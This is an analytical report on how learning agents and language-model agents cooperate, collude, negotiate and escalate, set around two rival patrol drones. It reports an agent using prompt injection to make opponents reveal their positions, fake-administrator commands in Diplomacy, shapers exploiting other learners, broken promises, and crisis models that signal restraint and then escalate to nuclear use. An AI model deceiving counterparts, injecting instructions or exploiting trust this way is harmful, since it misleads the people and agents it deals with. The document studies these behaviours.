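Ordinary learning lowers both p and q, so A crosses more often whatever B did. The shaping term raises p because rewarding B for turning back teaches B to turn back more, which benefits A. It lowers q for the same reason. A moves towards tit for tat although nobody programmed it to reciprocate. Once p reaches 75% and q falls to 25%, B's ordinary learning starts to raise y.

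In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, the play of two LOLA agents was consistent with tit for tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for two naive learners. The LOLA agents' average reward was −1.06, close to the reward for full cooperation.

In a version of Coins, LOLA agents with direct access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. An adversary wouldn't provide this access. LOLA agents that had to estimate the other agent's parameters from its moves picked up their own colour about 60% of the time, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

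LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. A more sophisticated version that expected to face LOLA gained no advantage, but Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary could beat LOLA by searching more widely for strategies.

Shaping works only if the opponent changes. If B's software is fixed during a patrol, A can influence B's learning only through the records that B's owner uses to retrain it. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the agent shapes the opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters. If B updates its estimate of A's intent during the flight, A can take into account how each manoeuvre will change that estimate.

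### Restraint that buyers pay for

Companies that set prices face a similar dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting the others, but all earn more if prices stay high. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that learning programs can learn this restraint without exchanging messages. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let programs set prices in simulated markets using Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each move in each situation. The programs learned to keep prices high. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then returned to high prices.

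There is also some evidence from a real market. Machine-learning pricing tools spread among German petrol stations after 2017, and profit margins rose only where several competitors used them. For the sellers, this is successful conditional cooperation, but drivers pay for it. Regulators try to prevent this kind of restraint between companies, although governments would welcome it between patrol drones.

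Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learning can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift when a program plays a copy of itself, provided it starts with suitably optimistic estimates of what cooperation will earn. While both copies defect, the estimated value of defection falls until it is lower than that of cooperation. Because the copies share one set of estimates, both start cooperating in the same round, so neither cooperates while the other defects.

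A real opponent wouldn't switch at the same moment, so the proof gives A's owner little reason to expect cooperation from B. The proof also doesn't apply to the drones' payoffs. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a crossing is followed by one week of mutual crossing, so B gains 2 this week and loses 2 the next. The proof requires the later loss to outweigh the gain, which is impossible if B values next week's payoff even slightly less than this week's. If the payoff for a lone crossing were 4 instead of 5, the loss would outweigh the gain as long as B valued next week's payoff more than half as much as this week's.

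Agents can also learn to coordinate through movement alone. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) trained teams of pursuers that could see one another's positions but could not send messages. At the start of training, the pursuers moved faster than their target, and they gradually lost that advantage. They learned to catch a target twice as fast as themselves, while the other methods tested failed once the pursuers slowed to 80% of the target's speed. The pursuers exchanged up to 0.375 bits per step, measured by how much one pursuer's position influenced another's move, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods.

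The pursuers shared a goal, so none had a reason to mislead the others, as a hostile B might with its flight path.

### Language models that shape and are shaped

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether language models could shape each other's learning. In its method, ShapeLLM, two copies of a 2-billion-parameter model play five episodes of 20 rounds each. One copy, the naive learner, updates after every episode. The other, the shaper, updates only after all five, so it learns from how its opponent changed. The shaper's prompt includes the last round's moves and a count of each outcome so far.

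The table shows average rewards per round. In the modified dilemma, the researchers gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated enough at first to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly withdrew its own cooperation. By the end, the opponent cooperated almost every time, even though the shaper almost never did. The opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by always defecting, so learning had made it worse off. The shaper did nearly as well against opponents that were much less cooperative at first.

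In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players, because the shaper earned most when both cooperated. Whether shaping helps or harms the opponent therefore depends on what the shaper's owner rewards. Retraining A on its encounters with B gives B's owner a way to influence A. As a precaution, A's owner could stop retraining and return to an earlier version whenever A's average payoff falls below what it could get by always crossing.

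The experiment used one small model that answered with a single word, so it is weak evidence of how easily an adversary could shape a larger model that reasons before choosing a move.

### A message channel compared with lessons

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) compares two simpler ways of getting language models to cooperate. Neither involved retraining, so the models learned only from their prompts.

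In the first experiment, four different models played a stag hunt. None cooperated without communication. When each could send a one-word message before moving, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. These results fit the theory that cheap talk helps most when players already want the same outcome.

The second experiment used a curriculum, a series of practice games leading up to a harder one. In the final game, four players could pay into a common pool and then pay to punish one another. After each practice game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons for the players' next prompts. Players who completed the full curriculum earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than players with no practice.

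The lessons seem to have caused the drop. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the same games but replaced the lessons with generic advice, the average rose to 251.1, above the 211.7 earned without practice. The curriculum had begun with very short prisoner's dilemmas, where defection made sense, and the models applied that lesson to a longer game where it didn't. Starting with a stag hunt might have taught them something more useful.

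Letting players send messages didn't always help either. When the final game multiplied payments into the pool by 1.6, a message channel raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou say that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4, the channel raised contributions to 100% and earnings slightly.

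### Training against varied opponents

Recent work has tried to remove the need to know how the other side learns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves. They learned to cooperate with each other.

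When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents at the start who they were facing, the agents ended up defecting. In Weis and colleagues' explanation, an agent that has to work out its opponent's strategy adapts during the game, so another agent can learn to extort it. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

But the same adaptability is a weakness if only one side has it. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. A's owner can't be sure which situation A will be in.

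Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a program to discover its own learning rule. During training, they repeatedly created exploiters that could see the agent's current policy and respond to it, then improved the rule against them. Once trained, the rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and experience, including the opponent's visible moves. It had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, some of which could see their opponents' policies or parameters.

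The rule still takes time to work. Lee and colleagues trained it over lifetimes of 100 matches, with an update after each match. At one match a week, one lifetime would take nearly two years of patrols.

### Which agents withstand an attacker?

A stricter test is to freeze a trained agent and then train an attacker to beat it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) ran this test. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning soon learned to exploit a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, and a similar attack worked against GPT-5 nano using little reasoning. The attacker could not exploit models trained with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. Cooperation was the best response to these models, and the attacker learned to cooperate.

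Advantage Alignment changes how much credit an agent gets for a move. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents is

credit = own advantage now + βγ × (own past advantages) × (other's advantage now)

An advantage is how much better a move turns out for an agent than the agent's average outcome in that situation. β sets the strength of the shaping, γ discounts the future, and the sum of past advantages gives less weight to older ones. A gets extra credit for helping B when the sum is positive, meaning earlier moves have gone well for A, and for hurting B when they have gone badly. This builds reciprocity into training without requiring B's parameters, and it also works with more than two agents.

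The attackers in that test wanted a high score for themselves. Some adversaries also want the other side to lose, and punishment works less well on them. Suppose B's owner subtracts half of A's score from B's. B then gains 3.5 instead of 2 from a lone crossing, and each week of mutual crossing costs it 1 instead of 2, so A needs four weeks of punishment instead of one to cancel the gain. If B's owner cares only about the difference between the scores, mutual crossing costs B nothing compared with peace, and no amount of punishment can cancel the gain. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that their reward-watching method has no general guarantee against opponents that set out to destroy value.

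An outside party could change the payoffs instead. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) trained a planning agent that gives learners extra rewards and penalties, chosen by predicting how these will affect their learning. Agents that would otherwise have defected learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off, but in others they still needed the incentives. Two rival navies would first have to accept such a planner, which is about as hard as getting them to accept an arbitrator.

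Before launch, A's owner can at least test the finished software by training an attacker against it with several goals, including one that rewards the attacker for A's losses. B's owner can run the same test if they capture one of the drones and copy its software.

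## What negotiation experiments with language-model agents show

At the disputed line, drones A and B are jammed and can communicate only by moving. In most bargaining experiments with language-model agents, both sides can also send messages, so the results don't transfer directly to A and B. But the experiments measure how agents concede, threaten and exploit each other when they can talk, which gives some idea of what the drones lose by being jammed.

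The simplest estimate of that loss comes from the stag hunt in which a one-word message raised cooperation from zero to 96.7%. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which private messages reduce the share of time that two parties spend in conflict but don't shorten each conflict. If that is also true at the line, jamming does most of its harm by letting more conflicts start.

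### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), copied the format of Axelrod's tournaments. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so only the prompts differed. Each agent met every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. In the chair negotiations, one side's gain was the other's loss. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding what mattered less to them.

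A second model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (being assertive and competitive and focusing on one's own interests). One of the researchers rated some of the prompts as a check.

Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in both kinds of negotiation. In the multi-issue negotiations, they earned fewer points per deal but more points overall. For example, an agent that reaches a deal in 80% of negotiations and earns 50 points per deal would average 40 points per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in 60% and earns 58 points per deal would average about 35. Dominant agents earned more points per deal but created less value for the two sides together. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

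This is fairly good news for restraint, because failing to agree does more harm in a territorial dispute than in the sale of a chair. But the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, and an opponent that met the same warm agent repeatedly would have more chance to learn how to exploit it.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages so that the model receiving them would obey. It got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less. It ranked in the bottom 4% of agents on its opponents' ratings of the experience. The agent with the best combined results analysed its own goals, its price limits and the other side's priorities before it began, and took steps to keep that analysis secret. It reached a deal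 in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. A drone that has no communication channel with its opponent can't negotiate like this, though the opponent can't attack it through messages either.

### Agents that bargain for opposed owners

An earlier study, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), found that aggressive bargaining wins better terms but makes more deals fail. It compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2 on a new test platform called NegotiationArena. In one game, two players had to agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. When the researchers told GPT-4, as the second player, to be cunning and insult its opponent, it got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. Its average payoff was still only about $49, roughly what it earned without the instruction, because more games ended with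 no deal. Pretending to be desperate worked better, raising payoffs by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) notes that newer models quickly made these results outdated, but the trade-off still appears in later work. In a scheduling test in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents told to use coercion won their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% of runs ended with no deal.

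Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in a market for real goods. Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals the employees carried out. In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

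The owners barely noticed the difference between the models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. An owner could therefore lose ground to a rival with a better agent and see no reason to complain, which avoids conflict but doesn't make the outcome fair.

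Telling agents to bargain aggressively did not significantly affect prices or the chance of a sale. This seems to conflict with the MIT result on dominance, but the sellers were colleagues, and Anthropic had not made the market especially adversarial.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal 98.4% of the time when the buyer moved first. But they took about three rounds to agree and, after accounting for losses from delay, kept only 66.7% of the possible gains. A theoretically rational benchmark agreed in one round and kept all of the gains. Agents that must agree quickly, such as two drones approaching each other, might not have time for a second round.

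In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their opponents' preferences. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the outcome. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual turns look more strategic but didn't make the final deals more efficient.

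Training seems to help more. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained with rewards calculated directly from its deals. It captured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, and still performed well against hostile opponents. Because its reward was its own surplus, this is evidence that training makes an agent harder to exploit but doesn't show that training makes it restrained.

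Model size predicts negotiating performance less reliably. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models negotiated better, while *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a clear trend with size only within Google's Gemini series.

### Promises in Diplomacy

The full version of the board game Diplomacy lets players exchange private messages before they move, but the messages aren't binding. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with strategic planning, reached human level at this version in 2022. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 analysis attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, not better communication.

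Cicero needed training on human games. Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models without such training. Each model played France against six copies of a small model. The researchers then used GPT-4o to identify promises in four models' messages and check them against the next set of moves. The table shows what share of each kind of promise the models broke.

| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support a unit |
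|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

All four models kept promises of restraint more often than promises of help. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would have limited them most. Incompetence may also explain the difference, because a player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but supporting another unit requires a correctly written order, and the models often got those wrong. The checker counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some apparent betrayals were probably execution errors. Even so, Kimi K2 kept only slightly more than half of its promises not to attack.

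Talking may also have made one model more restrained. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale, but with messages the gap was only 0.65 and not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. But each model played only 20 games with messages, and the researchers didn't report whether the two gaps differed significantly.

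In another experiment, one player had to win over six players that considered it an enemy, all running on Mistral Small. Apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and commands from a fake administrator in 31%. A channel that let an agent apologise to an adversary for overstepping a boundary would also let the adversary send it false orders.

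### Rewarding disarmament

In ordinary Diplomacy only one player can win, so players have little reason to make lasting peace. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring to reward disarmament. Each year, a player earns points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A player with five centres earns nothing if it has five units, but three points if it has two. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own total.

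Disarming saves points but leaves centres undefended. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified map with at least six players, all players can disarm early and none gains by rearming, as long as the others retaliate by seizing the centres of any player who does. Everyone earns more if they disarm sooner. But disarming before the final year also gives a player time to rearm, so the others must be able to rearm too and coordinate their response.

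GPT-4 and Claude 2 did well when they played copies of themselves, mostly by disarming together. The researchers then replaced one or two of the seven players with exploiters. An exploiter played like the GPT-4 agent until the other players had ten or fewer units in total or three game years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for conquest in the version of Diplomacy without messages. Near the end of the game, or once it held more than ten centres, it disarmed to collect points.

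A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The language models kept disarming while a neighbour behaved aggressively, and they failed to organise a joint defence although they had three rounds of messages before each move. Mukobi and colleagues called them "extremely dovish and credulous". Exchanging messages had helped the models cooperate, but it also let them keep believing an attacker's messages instead of judging it by its moves.

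The researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters, and the models they used are old. Newer models may be less credulous, but how peaceful they are depends heavily on their instructions. In Duffy and colleagues' ordinary Diplomacy games, Mistral Small's units stayed put in 59% of orders, and more aggressive prompts reduced this to 24%. A prompt that made the agents in Welfare Diplomacy harder to exploit could also make them less willing to disarm.

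### When refusing a threat works

Suppose the two owners' agents are negotiating over a fishing ground worth 10 to each side. B's agent demands all of it and threatens to destroy A's radar station if A's agent refuses. If B's agent carried out the attack, A's owner would lose 30 and B's owner would lose 4.

If p is the probability that A's agent gives in, the threat earns B's owner an average of 10p − 4(1 − p). This is positive when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. If A's agent always refuses, and B's owner knows this beforehand, the threat can only lose money, so B's owner has no reason to make it.

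But if B's owner thinks there is a 50% chance that A's agent will give in, threatening earns an average of 3. If A's agent then refuses and B carries out the threat, A's owner loses 30 instead of 10. The refusal comes too late to affect the decision to threaten. If a policy of giving in would draw a threat every time, a policy of refusing is better for A's owner only if it deters more than two-thirds of those threats.

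If B's owner carries out the threat after A's agent has refused, B's owner loses 4 and gains nothing in this dispute. A person might back down. B's owner can rule that out by programming its agent to attack automatically, which makes the threat more believable. But if A's owner has programmed its agent never to yield, and neither owner knows what the other has done, the radar station is lost. Some owners would also carry out a threat to impress future opponents or to make A's owner suffer, and refusal doesn't deter them. Language models also make threats in simulated nuclear crises, where a failed threat does far more harm.

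Owners can't assume that language models will respond sensibly to threats. In preliminary tests for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats (such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas) as readily as to real ones.

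### Making a failed negotiation less harmful

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives its agent to draw threats away from what the owner really values. A's owner could make A care as much about B's owner burning 4 units of its own money as about losing the radar station. B can then threaten to burn the money instead.

| A's agent's response | Threat to destroy the station | Threat to burn money |
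|---|---|---|
| Gives in | A loses 10, B gains 10 | A loses 10, B gains 10 |
| Refuses, and B carries out the threat | A loses 30, B loses 4 | A loses 0, B loses 4 |

If A's agent gives in half the time to either threat, the average loss to A's owner falls from 20 to 5, while B's owner still gains 3. B's owner would have reason to object to a policy of refusing all threats, but not to the surrogate goal, which leaves it no worse off. However, A's agent must sometimes surrender the fishing ground to prevent something harmless, because if it ignored threats to burn money, B's agent would go back to threatening the station.

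With these numbers, B's owner has no reason to prefer the new threat either. A's owner could create a reason by making its agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the station. But an opponent that did not know about the surrogate goal would still threaten the station, and A's agent would then refuse more often, which would raise the risk of losing the station.

Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. A prompt explaining the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best, but the team preferred a three-step method that came close and had fewer side effects. A model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat. A model given a fresh copy of the conversation,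 with no mention of surrogate goals, then decides how to respond. The team also tested whether models tried to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed this behaviour by 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The tests used older models such as GPT-4, allowed them only to give in or refuse, and didn't include a threatening agent that could choose which threat to make.

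Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements in which players can detect a broken promise by watching the game. In one kind, players promise not to use certain actions. In another, called a token game, agents announce moves, and their owners agree beforehand what each combination of announcements will mean in reality.

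For example, the drones' owners could agree that if both agents announce an attack, both drones will withdraw. Suppose each owner then gets 2 instead of the 1 they would get from fighting. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents would announce an attack and both owners would gain. In the stag hunt, however, making failure less harmful also makes it more likely. A should now hold only if it thinks the chance that B will hold is above one in two, instead of one in three. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's guarantees rely on assumptions, including that players treat games with the same structure in the same way, and this change alters the structure.

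The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that replace a bad outcome with a better one only if both propose the same replacement, and otherwise play as they would have without the scheme. This protects a program whose opponent doesn't use the scheme. But the programs' owners again need a focal point, because if they choose different improvements, neither takes effect.

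The main objection to surrogate goals is that B's owner has to know about A's new goal and believe in it. A's owner has a reason to lie, because it does best if B's agent threatens only to burn money and A's agent always refuses. B's owner can't readily inspect A's software, and a few refusals don't prove that A's owner lied. An honest agent that gives in half the time will refuse five times in a row about once in 32 runs. By then B's owner has burned money five times and may well go back to threatening the station.

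At the disputed line, A's owner would have to announce the surrogate goal before launch, and B's owner would have to load a suitable threat into B. Even then, jamming would stop B from delivering the threat during the encounter or telling A that it had burned anything.

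## Language-model agents in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play national leaders in wargames to see whether agents hold back when the worst outcome is nuclear war. The players in these games aren't jammed, and they command whole states instead of single drones, so the results apply only loosely to A and B. But some of the games include both deliberate deception and accidents, which the negotiation experiments mostly left out.

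### The first findings of escalation

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put eight copies of one model in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The nations could exchange messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even in a scenario that began without conflict. The nations tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one used a nuclear weapon.

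Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Another language model, GPT-3.5, acted as referee and described the results of each day's actions, which the nations read before they moved again. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists escalation by the referee as one way such games go wrong. If the referee described a routine naval exercise as a provocation, every nation would have a reason to respond.

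The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), they concluded that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". Few later studies have included people for comparison.

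### A tournament of nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who had co-written the study of prisoner's dilemma tournaments that included language models, simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. One state, Alpha, had more nuclear weapons, and the other, Beta, had the larger army.

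On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next action. It then declared a signal, which stated what it intended to do, and chose an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to nuclear war. Payne scored each action, but the models saw only the descriptions:

| Action | Score |
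|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to the positions held before the crisis | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Threaten to destroy major cities | 850 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1000 |

The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a lead of 5 points ended the game. Any action scoring 125 or more carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the game replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the resulting action was accidental.

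At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats against cities. Full nuclear war broke out three times, once because a model chose it and twice by accident.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

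Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actual nuclear use, the paper gives the figure as 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. Payne concludes that deterrence mostly failed, but these figures don't quite measure deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from going further. An opponent that stayed at the same level may have been deterred, but the figures don't count that as a success. The rate of de-escalation after milder actions would also be a useful comparison.

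### Why no model made a concession

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a concession gave away territory and earned nothing in return. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and the score didn't reward a peaceful ending. Unlike the stag hunt, the game had no outcome that was best for both sides.

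The scenario texts also discouraged concessions. According to one, allies would defect if the leader seemed weak, and according to another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The models were also given personalities to play. Alpha's president was cautious but anxious about looking weak, while Beta's premier was unpredictable, cunning and highly tolerant of risk. Gemini, playing the premier, wrote that it intentionally used its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, repeating a phrase from its assigned profile.

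Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is fairly good evidence that the profiles don't explain the differences between the models, but the profiles could still have made all three more aggressive.

The closest thing to a replication suggests that escalation depends heavily on the agents' objectives. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

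Each version had only a few runs. The players also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so League and Dawson can't tell which difference from Payne's game produced the restraint. An owner should still take the third version seriously, because "secure the line" is the kind of objective a patrol drone would receive.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point instead to training data. Published work on nuclear strategy deals more with threats and resolve than with ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where the text is unlikely to become training data. This could explain what models do once they have something to win, but training data alone can't explain why the same kind of player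 held back in two of League and Dawson's versions.

Panda and Reddie's main criticism is that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a serious problem for using such games to study human nuclear strategy, but it matters less for this report, which is about how autonomous agents behave.

All three of Payne's models have since been superseded, but newer models are also sensitive to how a crisis is presented. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the prompt primed them for coercion. The paper's definition of escalation included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result is only weak evidence about the use of force.

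### A reputation for restraint

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with no limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. This table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself:

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
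| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 mostly signalled restraint and then acted accordingly. Its opponents came to expect this and escalated. GPT-5.2 kept holding back as it lost territory, and it underestimated how forceful its opponents' next actions would be. Payne concludes that the model's reputation for restraint invited aggression.

This agrees with the simpler games and with Welfare Diplomacy, where opponents also exploited agents that kept cooperating. GPT-5.2's restraint did work when it played a copy of itself. That game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Claude's game against itself ended in a knockout after seven turns, though in a different scenario.

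GPT-5.2 generally preferred restraint, but it also made 241 of the tournament's 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") and often failed to carry them out. In one open-ended game, Claude called GPT-5.2's side "systematic bluffers". Opponents may have exploited GPT-5.2 because it held back, or because they no longer believed its threats. An agent with the same general preference for restraint that made few threats and carried out every one might have fared better, but the tournament didn't include one.

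Claude's signals misled opponents in the other direction. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when they scored below 200, but went further than its signals 70% of the time when they scored between 200 and 500. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later. Kydd's model predicts the same behaviour from a hostile player when the stakes start low.

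However, some of this pattern could arise by chance, because sorting actions by force tends to put those that overshot their signals in the higher groups, even if an agent deviates at random. Over all turns, Claude went further than its signal 18% of the time and fell short 11% of the time, while GPT-5.2 went further 10% of the time and fell short 15%.

The signals were also a poor way to reassure an opponent. The models could signal throughout, but in Payne's detailed description of a turn, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, alongside the action the other had actually taken. A signal could build a reputation, but it couldn't persuade the opponent to hold fire that turn.

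In one game, Gemini did respond to Claude's restraint by de-escalating. The scenario warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and Claude began by pulling its forces back to their starting positions, noting that the intelligence it had was only moderately reliable. After Gemini de-escalated, Claude escalated gradually and won.

### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of its open-ended games. The median of its highest score per game was 900 with a deadline and 175 without one. Near the end of one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

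GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, all of them games with a deadline. If the wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, the chance of this would be about 1 in 33, though a gap that large is somewhat more likely to appear for at least one of the three models compared. Differences between opponents don't fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline.

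The scenarios could explain part of the difference between games with and without deadlines. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so no comparison isolates their effect. The deadline scenarios involved a threatened nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the leader's government, and the text of one included the phrase "all options must be considered". Payne mentions earlier runs of the nuclear-attack scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still de-escalated. Those runs are the closest to a fair comparison, but they aren't among the 21 games.

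Payne thinks safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation instead of a firm limit, and that imminent defeat pushed it over the threshold. Ordinary strategic reasoning could produce the same change. On the last turn of a game with a deadline, as in a prisoner's dilemma played once, there is no later round in which restraint could be rewarded. The game also stopped at the deadline, so a state that launched a nuclear strike on the final turn faced no retaliation, whereas in a real crisis the other side could still respond with its surviving missiles.

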